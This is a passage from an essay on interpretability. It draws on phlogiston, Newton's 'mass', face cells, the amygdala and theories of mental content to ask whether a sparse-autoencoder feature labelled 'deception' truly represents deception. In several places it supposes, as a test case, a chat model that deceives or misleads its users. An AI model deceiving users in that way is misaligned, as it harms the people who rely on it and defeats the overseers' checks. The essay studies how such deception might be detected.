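In "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (1978), Philip Kitcher proposed solving this by assigning a referent to each use of a term instead of to the term as a whole. Some event fixes what the speaker is referring to in each use. A scientific term can have several such events behind it, which Kitcher collectively called its reference potential. When Priestley described how "dephlogisticated air" felt to breathe, the relevant event was his own contact with the gas, so he was referring to oxygen. When he explained the gas as air from which phlogiston had been removed, the relevant event was the introduction of "phlogiston" as the name for whatever burning bodies emit, and "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing.

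To decide which event fixes the reference of a given use, Kitcher asks which would best explain why the speaker said it, given his situation and beliefs. Priestley could refer to oxygen and still say something false about it. If he had miscounted how many minutes a mouse survived in the vessel, his figure would have been wrong about the gas in front of him. So Kitcher's method doesn't just use hindsight to count every true remark as about oxygen and every false one as about nothing. His distinction resembles Donnellan's between referring to a man in view and meaning whoever fits a phrase, except that here both uses appear in a single scientist's notebooks, often in the same words.

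Evidence against phlogiston came largely from weighing. Some metals gain weight when they burn. According to the NYU slides, the gain in a closed vessel equals the weight that the surrounding air loses, and the air also shrinks in volume. So the metal seems to take something in. Antoine Lavoisier built his rival theory on this evidence, proposing that the metal absorbs oxygen. A defender of phlogiston could reply that phlogiston had negative weight, or that the metal lost phlogiston while absorbing something else.

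Hasok Chang thinks that philosophers have overstated the importance of weight measurements. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* he notes that even Kitcher granted that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, and that Kitcher rested his case on the findings of the 1780s, above all on weights. Chang objects that weight was decisive only for chemists who already gave it priority. Lavoisier's system included caloric, a weightless substance of heat, and the false claim that all acids contain oxygen. It also couldn't explain why metals are so alike, which phlogiston theorists explained by saying that all metals are rich in phlogiston. Chemists now say that all metals have loosely held electrons, and that a burning metal gives electrons up to oxygen. Chang has suggested that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon, and that they might have reached ideas like this earlier if they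 had kept it.

That is a good defence of the people who kept using the word, but a weaker reason to think the word referred to electrons. Phlogiston was supposed to escape from the burning metal into the air, but the electrons stay in the calx, bound up with the oxygen. By 1790, each of the main surviving versions of the theory had also run into internal difficulties or taken on features that other believers in phlogiston rejected.

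### Newton's "mass" and the ether

Kitcher's method works only if there is a fact about which event lies behind each use of a term. Hartry Field had already argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that sometimes there is no such fact, using Newton's word "mass" as his example.

Special relativity has two quantities that resemble Newtonian mass. One is rest mass, m₀, which is the same for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, which grows with speed v:

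m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving. Multiplying relativistic mass by velocity gives the right momentum, but relativistic mass changes with speed. Rest mass stays constant, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is a quarter larger than rest mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, it is larger by only about five parts in a billion, so no measurement Newton could make would have forced him to choose between the two.

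Field concluded that "mass" partially denoted both quantities. A sentence of Newton's is then true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Mass does not depend on speed" is neither, since it holds only for rest mass. If Newton had asserted both of his beliefs in one sentence, that sentence would be false, because each quantity makes one half of it false, even though neither half is false by itself.

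Physicists today usually reserve "mass" for rest mass, but this doesn't establish that Newton meant rest mass, because the modern convention doesn't show which of his two beliefs he would have given up. He had no occasion to ask himself that question. The two beliefs first conflicted in an experiment in the early twentieth century, when physicists measured very fast electrons.

Something similar could happen to a feature's label. Suppose that when a model writes about a swindler, one mechanism represents the swindler's false statement, another represents the victim's false belief, and both are active on every text in the sample. "The deception mechanism" would then partially denote both. A researcher could use the label to say many true things before she found a text that activated only the first mechanism, such as one with a lie that nobody believes.

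Philosophers have long argued over the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light as air carries sound. The wave theory of light, which assumed the ether, had remarkable successes, including the correct prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a small round disc's shadow. But in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley could not detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity did not need it. Larry Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981) lists the ether with phlogiston and caloric. It argues that all three belonged to successful theories and none existed, so a theory's success is poor evidence that its central terms refer.

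Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg replied to Laudan in 1982 that "ether" may have referred after all, to the electromagnetic field, because the field carries light as physicists wanted the ether to do. Laudan objected that a term's reference would then depend on what the term was meant to explain, regardless of how the theory explained it. By that standard, Aristotle's "natural place" and Newton's "gravity" would refer to the same thing, because both account for falling stones.

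Laudan seems right that two terms can play the same explanatory role without referring to the same thing. His list still allows success to count as evidence, because a successful prediction may depend on only part of a theory. The bright spot follows from the mathematics of waves, whether or not the waves are vibrations in a material medium. Similarly, "deception" could correctly predict feature 4,117's activity on a hundred new swindler stories because those stories are also crime fiction. The correct predictions would then support the part of the label that "deception" shares with "crime fiction".

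### "Face cells" in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists often name brain cells much as interpretability researchers name features. They show an animal many pictures, record how strongly a neuron responds to each, and name the neuron after the pictures that excite it most. Charles Gross and his colleagues did this in the inferior temporal cortex, a region primates use to recognise objects, and found neurons that fired more for faces than for hands or other things. These became known as face cells.

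The same neurons also respond, less strongly, to clocks, fruit and single eyes. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for non-face images that would excite face cells as much as faces do. Their program generated images, measured a neuron's response to each, and used the most effective ones to produce the next generation. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces, 64 above it for the evolved images, and slightly below it for objects.

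Bardon and colleagues then asked people to describe the images in one word. Across the 39 images evolved from face cells, 14% of the answers were "monkey" and about 4% were "face". The image generator could produce recognisable faces, since "face", "man" and "woman" made up 63% of the answers for its imitations of face photographs. Bardon and colleagues concluded that the cells respond to visual features that tend to accompany faces, and not to faces as a category. The test relies on human judgement about what looks like a face, and a macaque might judge differently. People also chose "face" somewhat more often for these images than for images evolved from other cells, so the label had some basis.

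Another approach is to use pictures in which people see a face that isn't there, an illusion known as pareidolia. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight macaques 100 such pictures and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without the illusion. Face cells responded more to the illusory faces, as their label implies. The researchers then cut pictures into quarters and shuffled them. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. By a standardised measure, about 15% of the original effect remained in people who had not mentally reassembled the pictures, while the cells kept 37% of their preference in the central part of the region and 57% further forward. The quarters that contained the "eyes", shown one at a time, accounted for about 75% of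 the cells' preference. Seen alone, those "eyes" are parts of objects, such as the holes in a belt.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a cell's response to ordinary objects predicts its response to illusory faces. They used an artificial network trained to recognise objects to turn each picture into a list of visual features. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of those features to the responses to 140 pictures without real or illusory faces, then used the weights to predict how strongly the site would prefer illusory faces. The predicted and observed preferences had a correlation of 0.71 across 171 central sites and 0.76 across 95 sites further forward. Sharma and colleagues report that their laboratory had earlier predicted the preference for real faces from non-face objects in the same way. The artificial network had seen some faces during training, though not as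 a separate category.

If a cell's responses to belts and eggs are enough to predict its responses to faces, the cell may be using a general code for shape in which faces happen to score highly. The label "face cell" would then identify what the cell responds to most strongly but misdescribe what it computes.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that this account too was incomplete. They showed three macaques well over a thousand faces and 1,392 objects and fitted each cell's weights twice, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces. A cell with one general code should have the same weights both times, but the two sets were uncorrelated, and neither could predict the responses to the other kind of picture. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on artificial units built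 with a single code, and the two sets agreed.

When they split the response into 20-millisecond windows, they saw why. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two sets of weights matched, as the general theory predicts. At about 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces changed abruptly, while those for objects stayed the same. In one face area, 62% of the cells reversed their preference along the main dimensions, and new preferences emerged that helped tell one face from another. The switch was not a by-product of strong activity, because faceless animal bodies excited the cells more than some faces did but did not trigger it.

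Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that the two camps had been looking at the same thing at different times. Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a change from detecting a face to identifying whose it is, but Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside psychologist, thought it might equally reflect a change in conscious experience.

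Stimulating face-selective areas also distorts how primates, including humans, perceive faces, but not how they perceive other objects, which suggests that the cells help the animal perceive faces. So "face cell" refers to something real, and the description is partly right. Researchers needed half a century of recording, with images that no one would have put in the original sample, to learn which part was right.

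### The amygdala as a "fear system"

The name "face cells" overstated what excites those cells. In the case of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, people were wrong about what it produces.

In the standard experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, it freezes at the tone alone. Researchers call this fear conditioning, and they have traced the mechanism in detail. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. When they arrive together, the connections that carry the tone signal grow stronger. Later the tone alone can activate the lateral nucleus. The signal then passes to the central nucleus and on to the areas that control freezing, heart rate and stress hormones.

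Joseph LeDoux, whose laboratory did much of this work, was among the many who called the circuit the fear system. In *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), he described that as "a mistake that has led to much confusion". He did not withdraw any findings about the circuit, but he objected to the name because most people assume a fear system exists to produce feelings of fear, and he argued that this circuit doesn't do that.

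LeDoux's evidence came from humans, who can report what they feel. When experimenters flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala becomes active and the body reacts, but people report no particular feeling, even when asked to look for one. Some people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex also react to threats they are not aware of seeing, without obvious fear. Damage to the amygdala prevents conditioning but leaves people able to remember the experiment. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for conscious memory, leaves conditioning intact but prevents people from remembering the experiment. A woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel fear, a result that made headlines in leading journals. LeDoux says this was surprising only to people who thought feelings of fear come from the amygdala.

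The word had drifted into this meaning over several generations. The behaviourist Edward Tolman used terms like "fear" as shorthand for a relation between observable things, such as a threat and an animal's defensive behaviour, but O. Hobart Mowrer wrote that conscious fear caused the behaviour. LeDoux asked several researchers from the later behaviourist tradition what they had meant, and the four whose replies he reports all denied meaning a conscious feeling. Yet papers from that tradition describe frightened rats, and some put "fear" in quotation marks in one sentence and not in the next. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* adds that researchers often slipped into the everyday sense when discussing what their animal studies meant for patients. Journalists and scientists in other fields knew only that sense, so the public came to hear of the amygdala as the seat of fearful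 feelings.

LeDoux wanted researchers to talk about threats and defensive responses instead of fear. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) uses the name "defensive survival circuit" and attributes fear itself to circuits in the cortex. *Understanding fear means correctly defining fear itself, study concludes* (Medical Xpress, 2014) quotes him as saying that science still needs the word "fear" for the conscious feeling, which matters in human life and in mental illness. He also thinks that symptoms arising from conscious and nonconscious processes may need different treatments, so a drug that stops rats from freezing might leave a patient just as afraid.

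Other neuroscientists have defended different uses of the word "fear". In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, Ralph Adolphs defines fear as a state that explains an animal's behaviour towards threats, and he distinguishes that state from the experience of being afraid. By his definition, a rat can have a fear circuit that produces no feeling. Michael Fanselow, one of the four who had replied to LeDoux, also defines fear by its function, which is to protect animals from dangers such as predators. But he thinks a single integrated circuit leads from the perception of threat to both feelings and actions, so he disagrees with LeDoux about the facts as well as the word. Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that fear has any fixed anatomical profile. In her view, a brain assembles each instance from past experience to suit the situation.

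Adolphs adds that science will probably divide fear into different kinds, perhaps a dozen, that depend on different neural systems. Rodents use one circuit to respond to the sight of birds of prey and another for threatening members of their own species. In people with amygdala damage, fear of snakes differs from fear of suffocation. If he is right, even a purely functional "fear" may cover several kinds, as "jade" covered two minerals.

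Adolphs can accept all the evidence about unnoticed threats, so LeDoux's argument doesn't refute him. But it does show how an everyday word can mislead when researchers use it as a technical label. The researchers may have a private definition that makes the label true, but most readers will never see it. They will use the label to draw conclusions about feelings, and those conclusions can be false.

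### How much an active region proves

Russell Poldrack used the term "reverse inference" for reasoning from activity in a brain region to a mental process, such as concluding that a person must be afraid because a scan shows activity in the amygdala. Researchers usually work in the other direction, starting with a mental process and looking for the regions that become active. Reverse inference isn't logically valid, because other processes might activate the same region. In 2006, Poldrack calculated how much evidence it provided in one case.

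Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, took as his example the inference from activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Of the 869 that involved language, 166 showed activity in the region, or 19%. Of the 2,353 that didn't, 199 showed it, or 8.5%. Bayes' theorem combines these rates with the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that the task involves language:

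P(L | A) = P(A | L)P(L) / [P(A | L)P(L) + P(A | not L)P(not L)]

L stands for language and A for activity in the region. If the probability of language starts at 0.5, seeing the activity raises it to 0.69. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and by a common convention a factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence. A reader who starts at 0.1, because nothing about the task suggests language, should end at only about 0.2.

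The factor was 4.5 for a cube-shaped region 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack also warned that the database sorted experiments into coarse categories such as "language" and "attention", which may not match the processes the brain carries out. A more selective region would not solve that problem, because the calculation uses the categories without testing them.

The same arithmetic applies to a feature's input claim. Bricken and colleagues' figures for their Arabic feature imply a factor of more than 3,000, so activity in that feature is excellent evidence of Arabic. The researcher cannot yet calculate the factor for feature 4,117 without a count of how often it is active on honest texts, but even a large factor would not test the role claim.

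### No referent, several, or one wrongly described

"Vulcan" has no referent, and neither does "phlogiston" unless Chang's sympathisers can make a stronger case that it referred to electrons. The observations behind both names were sound. The names failed because people looked for what the descriptions required, such as a planet in the telescope or a loss of weight on the scales, and did not find it, and because rival theories then explained the observations without Vulcan or phlogiston. The label "deception" would fail in the same way if feature 4,117 stayed inactive when the model lied and "crime fiction" accounted for all of the feature's activity.

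When a name has partial referents, they occur together in every case its users have examined, so more cases of the same sort won't separate them. Physicists could separate rest mass from relativistic mass only at speeds high enough for the two to differ measurably. For "dephlogisticated air", Kitcher had to look at what Priestley was doing each time he used the term, because studying the gas can't settle whether he meant what was in his vessel or what his theory posited.

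Neptune, face cells and the amygdala circuit are all real, but people described them wrongly. Investigators could correct the descriptions because they could identify each thing without relying on its name. Once astronomers could see Neptune, they could track its motion and replace the orbit Le Verrier had calculated. Neuroscientists could test the same kinds of cell with stranger pictures, or ask people with amygdala damage whether they were ever afraid. Interpretability researchers have this advantage too, because feature 4,117 keeps the same coordinates if its label changes.

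Philosophers still dispute whether the word "ether" referred to anything real, though not for lack of experiments. Laudan and his critics accepted the same physics but disagreed about how much of a description can be false before a word stops referring. An engineer with a doubtful label can leave that question open, as long as she knows which of the label's implications are false.

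## What makes a component represent one thing rather than another?

Labeling feature 4,117 "deception" implies that it represents deception. Neither the feature's coordinates nor a history of people using the name can make that true. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a theory of content, which is what philosophers call an account of why an internal component represents, say, cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers developed such theories largely with animals in mind, and the frog is one of their standard examples.

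### The frog's "bug perceivers"

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. For each fibre, the researchers looked for the stimulus that produced the largest response, then worked out which aspect of it mattered by finding what they could vary without changing the response much. One type of fibre responded best to a small dark object that entered its part of the visual field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Neither changing the lighting nor moving a background picture of grass and flowers made a difference. In a passage reprinted online as *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, the researchers say they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

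A pipeline that labels features from their top examples copies the first half of this method and omits the second. But even the complete method doesn't settle what a signal represents. Frogs snap at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* quotes the observation that a frog will starve among food that keeps still. Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet dangled in front of it. The signal in its nerve was wrong if it represents a fly, or food, but right if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, and the recordings are the same in either case.

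### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with the idea of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. By his definition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out, a state carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | the state occurs) = 1

given certain background conditions. If the frog's signal sometimes occurs without a fly, it doesn't carry the information that a fly is present. Nothing can carry false information in this sense, so if representing were the same as carrying information, nothing could misrepresent.

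The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the same difficulty with a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, the fox has caused her "cat" state. The theory then implies that the state represents "a cat or a small fox", so her belief is true. The theory widens the content in this way for every apparent mistake, so it can't count any of them as mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

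Accepting a probability below 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose feature 4,117 is active on 1,000 passages, of which 900 contain deception and 980 come from crime fiction. The feature made 100 errors if it represents deception, 20 if it represents crime fiction, and perhaps none if it represents "crime fiction or advertisements for used cars". A researcher can always improve the fit by adding the exceptions to the description, so correlation alone favours a description under which the feature is never wrong.

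An engineer can decide what counts as a false alarm in her monitor, but she needs more than that standard to explain the network. If a model flags an honest shopkeeper for fraud, she might say that one of its components misrepresented him as a swindler. This explains the error only if the component was supposed to respond to swindlers and responded to him by mistake.

### What the signal is for

Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as when a damaged pineal gland can't secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. On the usual account, called etiological, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that caused natural selection to favour them.

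Dretske saw that this could leave the function unclear. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is an error if the function of their internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of cues covers everything the creature responds to. Philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

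Dretske's suggestion is still useful as a test. If a feature labelled "deception" responds only to words such as "swindle" and "con", it may represent only vocabulary. The label is more plausible if the feature also responds to a falsified figure in a spreadsheet, and if it starts responding to new kinds of trick once the model has learned to recognise them.

Ruth Millikan puts more weight on what uses the signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. It does so even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as splashes coincided with danger often enough for the response to be useful. In the frog, the system that shoots out the tongue uses the signal. That system's function is to obtain food, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents frog food.

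Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to. That system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Neander concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory still allows for errors, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

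The two theories give different answers about the lead pellet, and they could do the same for a feature. Suppose the earlier layers of a network make feature 4,117 active whenever a character flatters someone, and the later layers use this activity to predict that the character's promises will prove false. On Millikan's approach, the feature represents deceit, so its activity is an error when the flatterer is honest. Neander meant her theory for perception, but if we extend it to this case, the feature represents flattery and the same activity is correct. An engineer needs to know both what activates the feature and what has to be true for the later layers to use it successfully, so she doesn't have to choose between the theories, but a one-word label gives her at most one of these facts.

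Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that Dretske's and Millikan's theories have trouble with errors that occur every time. If objects have no colours, for instance, all our experiences of colour are mistaken in the same way. Similarly, if a network treated every work of fiction as an attempt to deceive, it would be hard to say whether its "deception" feature was always wrong about fiction or represented something else.

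### Does training give a component a function?

Natural selection didn't shape language models, but many defenders of these theories allow that learning can also create functions. Shea, whose theory draws on Millikan's, counts both learning and natural selection as processes that stabilise useful behaviour. Training a network seems to fit, because it repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error, so a component may have its present form because of what it contributed. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, mentions the view that functions are easier to specify for networks than for animals, because engineers write down the quantity that training optimises.

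One objection is that this quantity has nothing to do with lies or truth, since a language model first learns only to predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we keep track of the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. A network could likewise learn to represent deception because that helps it predict what swindlers say.

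A harder problem is that a chat model goes through several kinds of training. It might develop a feature for tracking villains in novels while learning to predict text, then learn in later training to use the same feature in conversations with users. Biology has similar cases. An emu's wings descend from wings selected for flight but no longer have that function, so some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples within a prompt should count too, and that researchers often want to explain tasks the model was never trained to do.

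SAE features raise a further difficulty. The SAE's training gave feature 4,117 the function of helping to rebuild activations, but only the language model's training could have given the corresponding direction a function in the language model. If that direction blends several mechanisms, or if later layers don't use it, it may have no function there.

Donald Davidson's Swampman case also raises doubt about whether history should matter. Swampman is an exact physical replica of Davidson, produced by a chance collision of particles. He has no history of selection, so etiological theories imply that none of his brain states represents anything. They imply the same about a network whose weights matched a chat model's by coincidence, even though it would mislead users in exactly the same way. Some philosophers avoid this result by defining a part's function as what it contributes now.

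Training probably gives some components functions in the sense these theories require, but it is hard to find out which functions. A researcher who has copies of the model from several stages of training could remove direction 4,117 from each copy and see which texts that copy then predicts less well. If the predictions got worse on crime fiction in general, including stories in which everyone is honest, that would be evidence that training had favoured the direction for something other than registering deception.

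### Harding's three conditions

Harding turns three conditions that philosophers widely accept into experiments, without trying to settle which theory of content is right. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a given task, and the component can misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

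To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the component's activity. The information that activity h carries about property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures how uncertain Z is before anyone looks at the activity, and H(Z | h) how uncertain it remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, in the standard measure, can't be lower than H(Z | h). So

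I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the test texts contain deception, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits would then show that the activity carries at least 0.7 bits of information about deception. For feature 4,117, the texts should include honest crime stories and lies outside crime fiction, in proportions such that crime does not predict deception.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a component represents something, because the network may ignore information that a probe can find. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

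To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes changing the activation so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the network then performs the task less well, it was using the information. One of her examples shows why the other predictions shouldn't change much. BERT, a language model from 2018, fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the change also scrambled the model's analysis of how the sentence fits together, the result doesn't show that BERT was using the information about number.

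For feature 4,117, the task could be to identify which characters in a story are trustworthy. The researcher would alter the activation along direction 4,117 until probes could no longer detect who was deceiving whom, and check that other probes could still detect crime, dialogue and mood. If the answers got worse, the model was using information about deception for this task. She would need a separate experiment to find out whether the model also uses that information when it misleads a user.

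The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one of its components represents "waltzes" as a verb. She shifts the component's activation towards the pattern that probes classify as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the component had misrepresented the word. To test feature 4,117, she could look for a crime novel in which the model treats an honest shopkeeper as a swindler while the feature is strongly active. She would then change the activation so that probes classify the shopkeeper as honest but still classify the text as crime fiction. If the model now treats him as honest, the feature had misrepresented him.

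A researcher may find that she can't change one reading without changing the other. Harding accepts that when two properties occur together closely enough in the training data, there may be no fact about which one a component represents. Nor can anyone check every other property. Harding recommends checking many of those that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, since probes take little compute. The test can therefore rule out an alternative such as "crime fiction" only if somebody has already thought of it.

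*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representations can leave misrepresentation out. That may be right about what representation is, but the condition is still useful for labels because it requires a researcher to decide in advance which texts the feature would be wrong to respond to. Otherwise she can keep adjusting the label to fit the exceptions.

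### Standards for belief-like states

If "deception" means that the model itself is lying, the label presupposes another representation, which must in some way register that what the model is telling the user is false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a component is enough like a belief to do this. A component can meet each standard to varying degrees. They wrote the standards for components that mark sentences as true or false, but the standards also apply to feature 4,117 with small changes.

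| Standard | What it requires | Test on feature 4,117 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The component is usually right where researchers know the answer | Compare its activity when the model gives a figure it has elsewhere identified as false with its activity when it gives a correct one |
| Coherence | Readings stay consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences | Ask for the same false figure in different words, and check that the activity stays high |
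| Uniformity | One way of reading the component works for every subject | Set a threshold on false financial figures, then apply it unchanged to medical and travel advice |
| Use | The component guides the output as a belief would | Change its activity and see whether the model's answers become more or less misleading |

Earlier work shows why a component should meet all four. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the probes were very accurate on their data, which contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a property that coincided with truth only on the original sentences. Other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, are harder to separate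 from truth because researchers can only use statements whose truth is already settled.

Researchers can check a component for coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent component shouldn't mark it as both even and odd. However, a component that tracks "what most Westerners believe" can pass this test as well as one that tracks truth, and a method that relied mainly on coherence also failed on negated sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negative. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this apparent lack of uniformity as weak evidence against a single representation of truth, though better methods might still find one.

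It is hard to test how a model uses a component because nobody knows the model's overall method for choosing its output. Accurate beliefs would help a model whether it deceives its users or informs them. So an experiment that makes a component more accurate and improves the model's performance doesn't show whether the model is honest.

### Labels that researchers impose afterwards

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes a more generous view of what steering can establish. He argues that people refer to Paris through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections, rather than through a single link between word and thing. They connect Paris with France and the Louvre, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and correct anyone who calls it the capital of Germany. Language models have never seen Paris, but training on human text builds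 parts of such profiles into their weights. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language.

Rhee applies this to feature labels. If a feature merely correlates with a category, the category may be "a retrospective label imposed by the investigator". If researchers can amplify or suppress the feature and the output changes to match, he regards the label as better supported, because the feature takes part in the model's computation. His main example is a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet and associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it led the model to bring up the bridge in many contexts. He takes this as evidence that the model has an internal profile of the bridge as a single entity.

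Rhee is right that a causal effect is better evidence than a correlation, but the effect doesn't by itself show which label is correct. Amplifying a feature for San Francisco landmarks would also be expected to make a model talk about the bridge, if the bridge were the feature's strongest association. Amplification also doesn't check that other properties stay the same, as Harding's test does, or show when the feature would misrepresent its input. If amplifying feature 4,117 fills a model's answers with card sharps and false heirs, the feature clearly affects what the model writes, but a crime-fiction feature could have the same effect.

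## Is there one stable mechanism behind each label?

Harding's tests are used to determine what a given component represents. But feature 4,117 may not be a component of the language model. It is an entry in the dictionary of a second network, the SAE, and retraining that SAE might produce nothing like it. In that case "deception" could fail to refer, as "Vulcan" did, because the model contains nothing suitable to name. Researchers have looked for this kind of failure by retraining dictionaries on the same model and by applying the same method to models that have learned nothing.

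### The same data, a different seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired features one-to-one across SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. This threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

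Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly increased the share of features found in at least one other dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

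Some of the unshared features had good labels. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a judge who read only this label predicted well where the feature was active. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, had a label about single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the model had a component for country names in citations.

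It doesn't follow that the model lacks one. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so the second may simply have missed something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated what the unshared features contribute. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated for every feature in one dictionary

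p = (number of other dictionaries that contain a match) / 95

About 52% of the features were stable (p ≥ 0.95) and 10% were unstable (p ≤ 0.05). The dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features in bulk, removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

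However, the unstable features were not just noise, because they lay in regions of activation space that recurred from one dictionary to the next, even though the individual directions did not. Suppose a model stores some information in a plane. Any two lines that cross in the plane can serve as its axes, so one seed may give one pair of lines and another seed a different pair. To test whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 80 ordinary directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the 80 nearly every time, but directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. If feature 4,117 were one of these lines, it would reflect real structure in the model, but the thing to label would be the plane.

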